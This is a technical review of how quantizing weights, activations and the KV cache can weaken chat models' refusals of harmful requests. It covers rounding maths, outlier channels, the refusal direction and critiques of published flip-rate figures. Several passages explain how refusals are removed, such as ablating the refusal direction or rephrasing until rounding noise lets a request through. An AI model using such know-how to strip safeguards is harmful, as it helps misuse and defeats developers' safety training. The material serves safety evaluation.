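# Safety effects of activation and KV-cache quantization compared with weight-only quantization

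## Weights, activations and the KV cache: what is rounded and what it saves

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers in fewer bits than the network used during training. Large language models usually run with 16 bits per number. At 8 or 4 bits, the same model fits on a smaller processor and often answers faster, but every stored number carries a small rounding error. Engineers have long checked whether a compressed model still predicts text and answers exam questions as well as before. Chat models have also learned to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, and rounding error can weaken this behaviour too. Engineers can round any of the several kinds of number a language model computes with, and rounding some kinds may weaken safety more than rounding others for the same saving in memory.

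### Weights, activations and cached keys and values

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that a stack of layers transforms one layer at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each position in the vector is called a *channel*.

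The *weights* are the entries of the matrices that the layers multiply these vectors by. They are set during training and stay the same for every request. The *activations* are the vectors themselves. The model computes them anew for each input, and the software can discard them once the next step has used them.

The *key-value (KV) cache* stores keys and values from attention, the part of a layer in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the layer multiplies each token's vector by two weight matrices to get a key and a value. The layer also computes a query for the newest token, compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and adds up their values in proportion to how well the keys match. Old keys and values never change, so the software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them for each new token.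 The cache therefore grows with the length of the conversation and the number of conversations the processor handles at once.

Weights are rounded once, before deployment, so the same errors affect every request. Activations are rounded each time the model computes them, which introduces new errors. Keys and values are activations too, but the software keeps them in memory, so a rounding error in one affects the computation of every later token.

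Implementations also differ in when cache rounding can first affect the output. KIVI, which compresses the cache to 2 bits, uses exact keys and values while the model processes the prompt and rounded copies only in later steps. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the refusals of eleven models and rounded every key and value before attention used it, so rounding error could affect the first word of the answer.

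*Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses a now-common notation in which W, A and KV stand for weights, activations and the KV cache, and the number after each gives its bits. W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and KV4 means a 4-bit cache. The number 16 marks whatever stays unrounded, as with the weights in W16A8.

Published methods quantize weights, activations and the KV cache to different bit widths. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists weight-only methods that use 2 to 8 bits, while its examples for activations mostly use W8A8 and its examples for the cache go as low as 2 to 4 bits. A difference between typical W8A8 results and typical cache results may therefore reflect the bit width as well as which values are quantized.

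### How rounding works

The usual scheme is uniform quantization, which Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out in full. It has three parameters: the bit width b, the scale factor s, which is the distance between neighbouring representable values, and the zero-point z, which is the integer code that stands for zero. A value x becomes an integer code and then, when the model needs it, an approximation of x:

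code = clip( round(x / s) + z ), with limits 0 and 2^b − 1

restored value = s × (code − z)

Xu and colleagues choose s so that the codes just span the data, which gives s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

Quantizing the numbers −1.0, 0.2, 0.47 and 2.0 to 4 bits gives each a code from 0 to 15. Their range is 3.0, so the step size is s = 3.0 / 15 = 0.2, and the zero point is z = 5. For 0.47, the quantizer computes 0.47 / 0.2 = 2.35, rounds to 2, adds 5 and stores the code 7. Restoring gives 0.2 × (7 − 5) = 0.4, an error of 0.07. Rounding error can't exceed half a step, which is 0.1 here.

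Suppose the value 14.0 now joins the group. The range grows to 15, the step grows to 1.0, and the two small numbers both turn into zero:

| Original value | Code at s = 0.2 | Restored at s = 0.2 | Restored at s = 1.0, with 14.0 in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.47 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 | 15 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 14.0 | – | – | 14.0 |

Clipping is the other source of error. If the quantizer keeps s = 0.2 and later receives the value 3.0, the formula gives code 20, the limit reduces this to 15, and the restored value is 2.0. Nagel and colleagues describe choosing s as a trade-off between clipping and rounding errors, because a wider range clips less but rounds more coarsely.

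Over the same range of values, 8 bits give 255 steps, 4 bits give 15 and 2 bits give 3, so a 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as an 8-bit step and a 2-bit step is 85 times as wide. Many implementations fix the zero-point at zero for simplicity. Some serving software instead uses 8-bit floating-point formats, which have uneven steps.

### Granularity

The value 14.0 made the rounding of its neighbours less accurate only because they shared its scale factor. *Granularity* is the number of values that share a scale factor. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a method for W8A8, distinguishes one scale for a whole matrix (per-tensor), one for each token (per-token) and one for each channel (per-channel). Group-wise quantization lies in between, with one scale for each block of, say, 64 neighbouring channels. Finer granularity usually lowers the error but requires some extra storage and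 computation.

In language models, the choice of which activations share a scale can determine whether the model works at all, because a few outlier channels hold far larger values than the rest. Xiao and colleagues simulated 8-bit activations in OPT-66B, an older open model, and averaged its accuracy over four standard tests. The model scored 69.5% at 16 bits. At 8 bits it scored 33.1% with one scale per tensor, 32.9% with one per token, and 69.4% with one per channel.

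Engineers cannot simply give each activation channel its own scale. A matrix multiplication sums over the channels of a token, and fast integer hardware finishes that sum before it applies any scale. No one can undo 4,096 different scales after the sum, so all channels of a token have to share one. Weight-only and cache quantization avoid this limit when the software restores the numbers to 16 bits before multiplying. Activations are therefore at a disadvantage even at the same bit width. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used a separate scale for each small group of weights or cache values, but a single scale per token for activations.

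Finer grouping does not always improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested several groupings for a 2-bit cache in Llama-2-13B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, where the 16-bit model scored 66.4%. Accuracy was 52.9% with per-token scales for both keys and values, 2.9% with per-channel scales for both, and 63.5% with per-channel scales for keys and per-token scales for values.

KIVI's explanation is that keys have outlier channels and values do not. Attention also draws mostly on a few tokens, so a per-token scale for values keeps errors in unimportant tokens from affecting the important ones. A per-channel scale for keys needs several tokens before it can be computed, so KIVI leaves up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits. A conversation shorter than 128 tokens gets no compression.

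The scale factor also depends on the range of the values being quantized. Weights do not change after training, so engineers compute their range once. Activations change with every input, and the survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes two ways to set their range. Static quantization fixes it in advance from a sample of calibration text. Dynamic quantization computes it during the run, which is slower but usually more accurate.

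Xiao and colleagues calibrated with 512 random sentences from a pre-training text collection. Red Hat's September 2026 tutorial, *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*, used 512 samples of encyclopedia-style text to prepare the weights and left the activation scales dynamic. Neither sample consists of chat requests, let alone ones that a model should refuse. If a harmful request produced larger activations than the calibration text did, a static scale would clip them. A dynamic scale would expand to fit them, but would round that token's other channels more coarsely.

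### Refusal training

A model trained only to predict internet text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. When the request is harmful, the better answer is a refusal.

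This training changes the model's ordinary weights rather than adding a separate filter, so refusal depends on the same activations as everything else the model does. Earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite traces refusal to a few directions in activation space and finds that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. Both findings make it plausible that a small disturbance could turn a refusal into a different response.

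When a model does not refuse a harmful request, it may give a useful answer, a harmless answer, or nonsense because the model is broken. Only the useful answer directly helps someone with bad intentions, and common measures differ in how well they detect it.

### Measuring lost refusals

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as successful attacks. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures it on AdvBench, a list of 520 malicious instructions. The result depends heavily on the judge. Older studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't", as a success. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method counts "I think it's illegal" and a row of hash signs as successes.

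Zhang and colleagues turned to a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, but it also made mistakes. In one example, a word puzzle concealed a question about money laundering. The model being tested solved the puzzle, warned that laundering is illegal and suggested a financial adviser, but the classifier still marked the answer as harmful. They then labelled another 120 answers by hand and retrained the classifier on them.

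A low ASR can also mean that the model no longer works. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that sets small activations to zero instead of rounding them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR rose from 0.19% for the untouched model to 57.12% when the method zeroed half of the activations. It fell to 0.02% when the method zeroed 90% of them, but by then the model could hardly predict ordinary text.

The *conditional flip rate* is the share of the 16-bit model's refused requests that the rounded model does not refuse. Xu and colleagues use it as their main measure because it leaves out requests that the 16-bit model never refused, which would dilute the result. It also leaves out requests that only the rounded model refuses.

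With KV4, Mistral-7B had a conditional flip rate of 15.2% on AdvBench, which Xu and colleagues describe as a loss of 15.2% of its refusals. The 16-bit model refused 63.1% of the 520 requests, or 328, and about 50 of those refusals flipped. But the rounded model still refused 61.9%, or 322, so it must have refused about 44 requests that the 16-bit model had answered. The net loss was 6 refusals out of 328, under 2%. The flip rate does measure a real effect, because a person who sends one of the 50 flipped requests gets past a refusal that used to hold. But flips in the other direction offset much of that effect, so ASR and the overall refusal rate would hardly change.

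A flip is not necessarily a harmful answer either. Xu and colleagues sorted answers with WildGuard, a safety classifier whose refusal label is either "refused" or "complied", so even gibberish gets one of the two. They checked these labels against those of people following a stricter rule, which counted an answer as compliance only if it gave usable harmful help and counted garbled text as a refusal. WildGuard agreed with the people's final labels on 94.0% of 200 answers.

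This is reassuring overall, but one case is hard to interpret. With KV4, Qwen-2.5-7B flipped on 90.3% of its refusals by WildGuard's labels and 90.5% by human labels, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.5 to almost 45,000. A model this degraded seems unable to give usable help with anything.

*Perplexity* has an exact definition. For a text of n tokens it is

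exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually compute it on encyclopedia text, which contains no requests to refuse, so it is a good alarm for a broken model and a poor one for lost refusals. In the Mistral case it rose only from 5.22 to 5.37. It is still the cheapest way to tell whether a low ASR or a high flip rate comes from a model that has stopped working.

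The last group of measures consists of *multiple-choice safety scores* and similar classification tests. Li and colleagues measured "trustworthiness" with ETHICS (moral judgements about short scenarios), TruthfulQA (whether the model repeats common falsehoods) and AdvGLUE (language tasks with deliberately misleading wording). They recommend W8, W8A8 or KV8 for models below 7 billion parameters and W4, W4A8 or KV4 from 7 billion upwards, because these settings reduced accuracy on the tests by less than 2%. None of the tests includes requests for harmful help, so the advice has little bearing on refusals.

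Lu and colleagues ran similar tests on weight-only quantization and counted most refusals as errors. Under this scoring, a quantized model would lose points if it refused more often and could gain points if it stopped refusing.

### What rounding saves in Llama-3.1-8B

The memory side is simpler, since it needs only a few multiplications. Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion parameters by the count of the hosting firm GigaGPU's *8B LLM VRAM Requirements*. At 2 bytes each they take 16.1 GB, at 1 byte 8.0 GB and at half a byte 4.0 GB. (A GB here is a billion bytes. A GiB is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more.)

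Real files come out slightly larger than this. In Red Hat's tutorial, whose size figures are actually in GiB, quantizing the model to W8A8 reduced it from 14.9 to 8.0, while exact halving would give about 7.5. Most of the gap comes from the output layer, which Red Hat left at 16 bits. That layer maps 4,096 channels to about 128,000 tokens, so it has roughly half a billion weights, each taking one extra byte. The file also has to hold the scale factors.

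The cache size per token follows from the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. Attention runs in parallel parts called heads, and the file lists 8 heads for keys and values with 128 numbers each. Each token therefore adds 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers for its key and as many for its value in each of the 32 layers, or 65,536 numbers in all. At 2 bytes each, they take 128 KiB. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes exactly 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights.

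| Setting | Weights | Cache per token | Saving against 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits throughout | 16.1 GB | 128 KiB | – |
| W8 | 8.0 GB | 128 KiB | 8.0 GB |
| W8A8 | 8.0 GB | 128 KiB | 8.0 GB |
| W4 | 4.0 GB | 128 KiB | 12.0 GB |
| W16A8 | 16.1 GB | 128 KiB | none in the weights |
| KV8 | 16.1 GB | 64 KiB | 64 KiB for each cached token |
| KV4 | 16.1 GB | 32 KiB | 96 KiB for each cached token |

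W8 and W8A8 have the same entries because activations take up very little memory. The vector that enters a layer for one newly generated token is 8 KiB at 16 bits, and the software can free that memory as soon as the layer finishes.

The benefit of A8 is speed. Xiao and colleagues explain that 8-bit weights alone halve the storage, but a processor's fast integer circuits need both factors of a multiplication in 8 bits. With both in 8 bits, SmoothQuant ran up to 1.56 times as fast as the 16-bit model. Weight-only quantization can also increase speed by reducing traffic between memory and processor, but Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) note in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that this gain levels off in large models, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. According to Li and colleagues, weight-only quantization helps most while the model writes its answer one token at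 a time, and 8-bit activations help most while it reads the prompt.

The label W8A8 does not specify the precision of the KV cache. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that a system with 8-bit weights and activations can also store its keys and values in 8 bits. Such a deployment is W8A8 with KV8, and its savings and risks include those of quantizing the cache.

W16A8 is harder to justify for deployment. Zhang and colleagues used it to isolate the effect of activation rounding, and it is the right design for that purpose. They also list a twofold speedup for it, which is hard to reconcile with the hardware's need for two 8-bit factors. With the weights at 16 bits, the model takes as much memory as before. A safety loss at W16A8 therefore shows what 8-bit activations can do, but it is little help in judging how much safety is lost when quantization saves memory.

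### Two kinds of equal savings

"Similar memory savings" can therefore refer to two different comparisons. W8 and W8A8 use the same number of bytes for weights, so any extra loss of refusals under W8A8 is a tradeoff for speed, provided that both versions round the weights the same way. They often round them differently. SmoothQuant, for example, shifts part of the outlier problem from the activations into the weights before it rounds either.

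Quantizing the KV cache saves as much memory as quantizing the weights only when enough tokens are cached. KV8 saves 65,536 bytes per token, so it matches the 8.03 GB that W8 saves at about 122,500 tokens. KV4 saves 98,304 bytes per token and matches W8 at about 82,000 tokens. W4 saves 12.0 GB, which KV4 matches at about 122,500 tokens. KV8 would need about 184,000 tokens to match W4, which is more than a single conversation can hold.

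These totals cover all the conversations in memory at once. If twenty users have 4,096 tokens each, the cache holds 81,920 tokens, and KV4 and W8 save almost the same amount of memory. For one user with 1,000 tokens, KV4 saves about 98 MB, close to 1% of what W8 saves.

The context length at which the KV cache becomes as large as the weights also depends on the model's design. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four query heads shares one key head and one value head. Without this sharing, the cache would be four times as large and would match the weights in size at a quarter of the context length.

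Operators can round both the weights and the cache, which Li and colleagues describe as common practice for large batches and long texts. Once W4 has reduced the weights to 4.0 GB, a 16-bit cache takes more memory than the weights beyond about 30,600 tokens. Past that length, most of the remaining savings are in the cache.

Safety tests rarely approach these lengths. Xu and colleagues capped each answer at 256 tokens, and the AdvBench requests are short. A 300-token test conversation has a 39 MB cache, of which KV4 saves 29 MB, less than half a percent of what W8 saves. Comparing KV4's flip rate from such a test with W8's is an equal-memory comparison only if the server holds hundreds of these conversations at once, or if KV4 flips refusals at the same rate in much longer ones.

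## The theory: outlier channels, refusal directions and rounding error

There is a theoretical argument that rounding activations should weaken refusal more than rounding weights does. It has four steps:

1. A few activation channels hold values far larger than the others, and weights have nothing comparable.
2. When all channels share a scale factor, the large values make the step too wide for the small ones.
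3. A model's decision to refuse depends on only a few directions in the space of activations.
4. Rounding error therefore drowns the refusal signal before it does much harm to anything else.

There is good evidence for the outliers and for the claim that a few directions control refusal. The final step is the weakest. It depends on the size of the refusal signal relative to the rounding error. Xu and colleagues, who give the most mathematical version of the argument, assumed that ratio instead of measuring it.

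### Outliers in activations, weights and the cache

Li and colleagues measured outliers with *kurtosis*, the average of the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power magnifies extreme values, so a handful of them can push the result into the thousands. The measurements below are averages over the layers of LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the others.

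| Tensor | Largest magnitude | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | Largest ÷ standard deviation | Typical 8-bit error ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.54 | 0.02 | 4.93 | 27 | 6% |
| KV cache | 11.99 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 12 | 3% |
| Activations | 27.11 | 0.30 | 1,167.38 | 90 | 21% |

The error column uses one scale factor per tensor and a zero-point of zero. The 8-bit step is the largest magnitude divided by 127, and the typical (root-mean-square) rounding error is the step divided by √12. These figures are rough because 0.02 is rounded and real methods use finer-grained scale factors for weights and cache values.

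By these averages, the KV cache looks more like the weights than the activations, so the outlier argument doesn't automatically apply to it. But an average can hide a problem in a single layer. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues traced most of the damage from cache rounding to the first layer.

Activation outliers also vary widely within a model. Li and colleagues found a kurtosis of 15 for the vectors entering two of the three matrices in LLaMA2-7B's feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that follows attention), and about 154,000 for those entering the third.

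Outliers are so harmful to other channels because they stay in the same channels. Xiao and colleagues found values roughly 100 times larger than most others in a small fraction of channels, and those channels were large for every token. If the largest value in a tensor is m and the largest in channel i is m_i, then channel i gets about 256 × m_i / m of the 256 available levels. If m is 100 times m_i, that is two or three levels. One scale per token did no better than one per tensor in the OPT-66B test because every token contains the outlier channels.

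Some outliers, called *massive activations*, appear at the first token, always in the same few channels. When one scale covers the whole tensor, they make the rounding coarser for every token. A separate scale for each token would limit this effect to the first token.

Engineers can't simply delete the outliers. Researchers identified outlier dimensions in 2021 and found that removing them significantly lowered performance, according to the survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Redesigning the model may not get rid of them either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether outliers arise because one vector has to carry everything, by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The same kind of outlier reappeared inside that channel. Both models are tiny by current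 standards, so a larger one might behave differently.

The general damage from outliers depends on the model family. *ZeroQuant-V2* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) rounded the weights alone and then the activations alone in two older families, OPT and BLOOM, using one scale per token for the activations. OPT-13B had an average perplexity of 11.22 both at 16 bits and with 8-bit weights. With 8-bit activations, it rose to 3,171 with the zero-point fixed at zero and to 15.36 with a movable zero-point. A movable zero-point helps when the outliers share a sign, because a symmetric grid puts half of its codes on the empty side. BLOOM-7.1B's perplexity barely changed, rising from 14.96 to 15.28 at worst.

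Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerate weight and cache rounding better but activation rounding worse. In OPT models, activation kurtosis rose from 545 at 1.3 billion parameters to 4,945 at 66 billion. In LLaMA2 models, it rose only from 1,167 at 7 billion to 1,279 at 70 billion.

At equal bit width, activation rounding therefore does more damage than weight rounding, at least in models with strong outliers and no countermeasures. But a model with a perplexity of 3,171 is broken, so these tests provide little evidence about models that still work but have lost their refusals.

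### How rounding errors reach a layer's output

The basic operation in a layer is the product WX, where W is a weight matrix and X holds the activation vectors of the tokens as columns. Rounding adds an error to each factor, ΔW and ΔX, and the output becomes

(W + ΔW)(X + ΔX) = WX + ΔW·X + W·ΔX + ΔW·ΔX

Weight-only quantization produces the error ΔW·X. W16A8 produces W·ΔX, and W8A8 produces all three error terms.

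In LLaMA2-7B at 8 bits, with one scale for each tensor, the typical weight error is 0.0012 and the typical activation error is 0.062. Multiplying each error by the standard deviation of the other factor gives one channel's contribution to one output number, which is about 0.0004 for ΔW·X, 0.0012 for W·ΔX and less than 0.0001 for ΔW·ΔX. Activation rounding in this case contributes about three times as much error as weight rounding.

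This lead can disappear if the weights have fewer bits. With 4-bit weights and a single scale, ΔW·X contributes about 0.007, more than five times as much as 8-bit activations. If the weights are quantized in groups of 64 and the largest weight in a typical group is about 0.05, the contribution falls to 0.0006, half that of 8-bit activations. Whether W4 or W8A8 has the larger rounding error therefore depends on the granularity of the weight quantization.

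Outliers also make weight-only quantization less accurate, because they amplify the errors in the weights they are multiplied by. A weight error of 0.0012 multiplied by an activation of 27 adds an error of about 0.03 to the output, as much as 80 ordinary errors of 0.0004 would if they all had the same sign.

Because the weight error ΔW stays fixed, engineers can reduce its effect before the model runs. Yao and colleagues describe GPTQ, a widely used method for rounding weights, which chooses the rounded matrix Ŵ to minimise ‖Wx − Ŵx‖² over sample activations x. GPTQ doesn't remove the rounding errors, but it arranges for them to cancel on inputs like those in the sample. Nobody can do this in advance for activations, since the values to be rounded don't exist until the request arrives.

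GPTQ cancels weight errors only along directions that its sample text exercises. If the sample has no harmful requests, the method does almost nothing to reduce errors that matter only for those requests. Because weight errors are fixed, they affect all requests of a kind in the same way and could weaken refusal systematically, but an engineer can find such an error by testing the rounded model once. Activation errors vary with the wording of a request, so an attacker could keep rephrasing until one version got through.

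Errors in the KV cache affect the output differently, because attention weights depend exponentially on how well each key matches the newest token's query q. If rounding changes a key by Δk, the match score changes by q·Δk divided by a constant. The token's weight is multiplied by the exponential of that change before the layer rescales the weights to sum to 1, so a score error of 0.7 about doubles the weight before rescaling. An error in a stored value is only averaged into the output with the other values. This difference fits Xu and colleagues' finding that rounding the keys alone causes most of the lost refusals in nearly all of the models they tested.

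### The refusal direction

Evidence that refusal depends on few directions comes mainly from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a chat model, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

They then removed this direction from the activations at every layer and every token. With r scaled to length 1, the new activation is x − (x·r)r. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

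Removing the refusal direction can have little effect on a model's other abilities. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of removing it from four open models. Qwen3-4B lost 0.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its perplexity rose by 0.02 from 10.50. This is the strongest support for the idea that a model can lose its refusals while standard quality checks stay normal. However, the same operation lowered Phi-4-mini's MMLU score by 22 points.

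Later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. The review also reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and that some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, but pushing activations along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

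Activations from refusals of harmful requests still seem to vary along relatively few directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the leading component explained more of the variance in these activations than in those from mistaken refusals of harmless requests. The mistaken refusals needed substantially more components to reach 80% of the variance.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, suggest that the single-direction and many-direction accounts describe two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on its post-training recipe, not its architecture. That is plausible, but testing it would require models that differ only in post-training, and their eleven models include no such pair.

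All of these accounts put refusal in a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, but that alone does not make it fragile under rounding. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely, at all layers and tokens, whereas rounding adds small errors in every direction, and only a small part of that error falls on the refusal direction.

### Whether rounding noise drowns the refusal signal

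Suppose rounding adds an independent error of typical size σ to each of 4,096 channels. The error vector is about 64σ long, but its component along any single direction is typically about σ. The effect on refusal depends on how σ compares with the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction r.

That difference can be large even if it is small in each channel. If 2,000 channels each shift by 0.1, the shift along r is 0.1 × √2,000, or about 4.5. This is about 70 times the typical 8-bit activation error from LLaMA2-7B, which was 0.062. The quantization step there was 0.21, so each channel's shift is less than half a step. The combined shift survives rounding only because rounding errors are positive in some channels and negative in others, so they mostly cancel in the sum.

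Rounding errors stop cancelling when the quantization step becomes much wider than the values. If the outliers make the step so wide that all 2,000 channels round to zero, the whole shift of 4.5 disappears. A shared scale can wipe out a refusal signal, but only if the step is wider than the values in the channels that carry it, which is much more likely at 2 to 4 bits than at 8.

In Xu and colleagues' analysis, a model refuses when a weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold, and the margin m is the amount by which a request exceeds it. If the noise is normally distributed with effective standard deviation σ, the probability of losing the refusal is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A request with a margin of 3σ at 4 bits has a 0.1% chance of losing its refusal. The quantization step is 15/7 times as wide at 3 bits and five times as wide at 2 bits, which increases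 σ in proportion and raises the chance to 8% and 27%, respectively. This accounts for refusals that seem secure at one bit width and start to fail at the next.

The noise model can't explain the worst results, though. For any positive margin, it predicts a flip probability below 50%, because zero-mean noise pushes a request away from the threshold as often as towards it. Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at KV4 was 90.3%, and Xu and colleagues measured 91.8% for Gemma-2-9B at KV2. Either the errors push consistently away from refusal, as they would if rounding erased the signal, or the language model itself has broken down, as Qwen's perplexity suggests.

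Xu and colleagues' best-known figure is that safety features are 10² to 10³ times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the representation as a whole. To derive it, they define α as the average energy (squared size) per dimension in the safety subspace, divided by the average energy per dimension overall. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the safety subspace has a signal-to-noise ratio α times that of the whole, and is 1/α times as vulnerable. The algebra is correct, but the appendix with the proof only assumes that α is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². They did not measure α, although their abstract presents the result as a finding.

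Measuring α might not help much either, because outliers inflate the overall average it is measured against. Suppose 41 of a vector's 4,096 channels hold values 100 times as large as the others. The average energy per channel is then about 101 times that of an ordinary channel, so any direction made up of ordinary channels has an α of about 0.01 and counts as 100 times more vulnerable. This would also apply to directions that encode grammar or arithmetic, and damage to those would show up in perplexity. An α of 0.01 therefore wouldn't explain why refusals fail first.

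### The channel-geometry bound

Xu and colleagues also derive a formula for how much a finer scale should help. Take b-bit rounding, and let R_c be the range of channel c, meaning its maximum minus its minimum over all tokens. Let R be the largest of these ranges and S the set of channels that matter for safety. With one shared scale, every channel has a step of R / (2^b − 1). With a scale of its own, channel c has a step of R_c / (2^b − 1). The mean squared error of rounding is the squared step divided by 12, so the share of squared error in S that separate scales remove is

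PCR_MSE = 1 − mean(R_c² over the channels in S) / R²

Suppose the widest channel has a range of 40 and the cache has 4 bits, which gives a shared step of 40/15, or 2.67.

| Range of every safety channel | Squared error, shared scale | Squared error, own scale | PCR_MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.0015 | 1 − 4/1,600 = 0.9975 |
| 38 | 0.593 | 0.535 | 1 − 1,444/1,600 ≈ 0.10 |

If the safety channels are narrow, which Xu and colleagues call "outlier-crushes-safety", separate scales remove nearly all of the error. If they are almost as wide as the outliers ("outlier-as-safety"), separate scales make little difference because these channels already had most of the available levels. Xu and colleagues also define a PCR measured in lost refusals and use that one for diagnosis. It should rise and fall with PCR_MSE if refusal gets steadily less reliable as the error grows.

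The error formula holds when a channel's values spread over several steps, but it fails for narrow channels. A channel with a range of 2 doesn't span even one step of 2.67. If its values lie between −1 and 1, all of them round to zero. The squared error is then about 0.33 instead of the 0.593 the formula gives, so PCR_MSE hardly changes. But the error now cancels the signal exactly instead of acting as noise, so the channel carries no information. If the values lie between 0.5 and 2.5, some round to 0 and others to 2.67, which turns small differences into large jumps.

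PCR_MSE also doesn't depend on the number of bits. At 8 bits the shared step in the example is 0.16, so a channel with a range of 2 spans nearly 13 steps. The formula still gives 0.9975, because it is a ratio of two errors that shrink in proportion. A high value means finer scales would remove most of the damage, even when there is little damage to remove.

Overlap with outliers doesn't guarantee a low PCR_MSE either. If ten channels matter for safety, one with a range of 40 and nine with a range of 2, PCR_MSE is 0.90. Xu and colleagues note that overlap alone gives only a weak bound, and that PCR_MSE approaches zero only if every safety channel is nearly as wide as the widest.

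Another gap comes from defining R as the largest range of any one channel. The outlier channels that Xiao and colleagues described are consistently large and vary little from token to token. A channel that stays between 38 and 40 has a range of only 2, but it forces a shared symmetric scale to reach 40. The resulting quantization step is too coarse to preserve the information in the channel's small variation. A symmetric scale for that channel alone would also have to reach 40, so preserving the variation would take a movable zero-point.

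### Whether refusal sits in the outlier channels

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens when safety features and outliers share channels. When defining the measure, they write that such features are "already well-resolved" under a shared scale, but in their closing discussion they write that shared scale factors "crush the very features they must preserve" in the same models. The formula supports the first statement. A wide channel can still lose refusals at 3 bits because it has at most seven steps, but the shared scale doesn't cause that loss. The constant-outlier case, which the formula doesn't cover, could also produce heavy damage that separate symmetric scales fail to repair.

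None of the paper's models is a clear example of the overlap case. The paper sets the threshold for that case at a measured PCR below 30%, and the lowest PCR among the eleven models in its main results is 50%.

Their most direct test rounded selected channels in the layer where rounding did the most damage. At the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, with 3-bit keys and values, they got these flip rates on the 515 AdvBench requests that the 16-bit model refused:

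| Channels rounded | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|
| All, one shared scale | 82.9% |
| All, one scale per channel | 21.4% |
| All except the outliers | 75.1% |
| The 5% with the largest magnitudes (outliers) | 16.1% |
| A random 5% | 0.0% |
| The 50% with the smallest magnitudes | 0.0% |

Most of the damage came from rounding ordinary (non-outlier) channels, even in the model that Xu and colleagues use as their example of overlap. Outlier channels still matter more than their number suggests, since rounding a random 5% of channels flipped no refusals. The pattern in Mistral-7B was similar but weaker, with 15.2% for the ordinary channels, 6.1% for the outliers and 3.0% for a random 5%. For the cache, refusal therefore seems to depend on both kinds of channel, but mostly on the ordinary ones.

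The activations also give a reason to expect outlier channels and the refusal direction to differ. The refusal direction r is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so an outlier channel that holds nearly the same large value on both almost cancels out. Outlier channels would contribute much to r only if their values changed with the harmfulness of the request.

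Siu and colleagues measured how r is spread over the channels of the main activation vector in four models. The number of channels with unusually large entries ranged from one in Phi-4-mini to eight in Qwen3-4B, and it took 51% to 54% of the channels to make up 95% of r's squared length. A random direction with normally distributed entries would need about 55%, so r is hardly sparser than chance, although they describe it as sparse and aligned with particular channels. As a control, they rotated r at random and found that removing the rotated vector no longer disabled refusal. But they didn't rotate the activations with it, so the rotated vector was unrelated to refusal, and the result would have been the same if r had been spread evenly over all channels.

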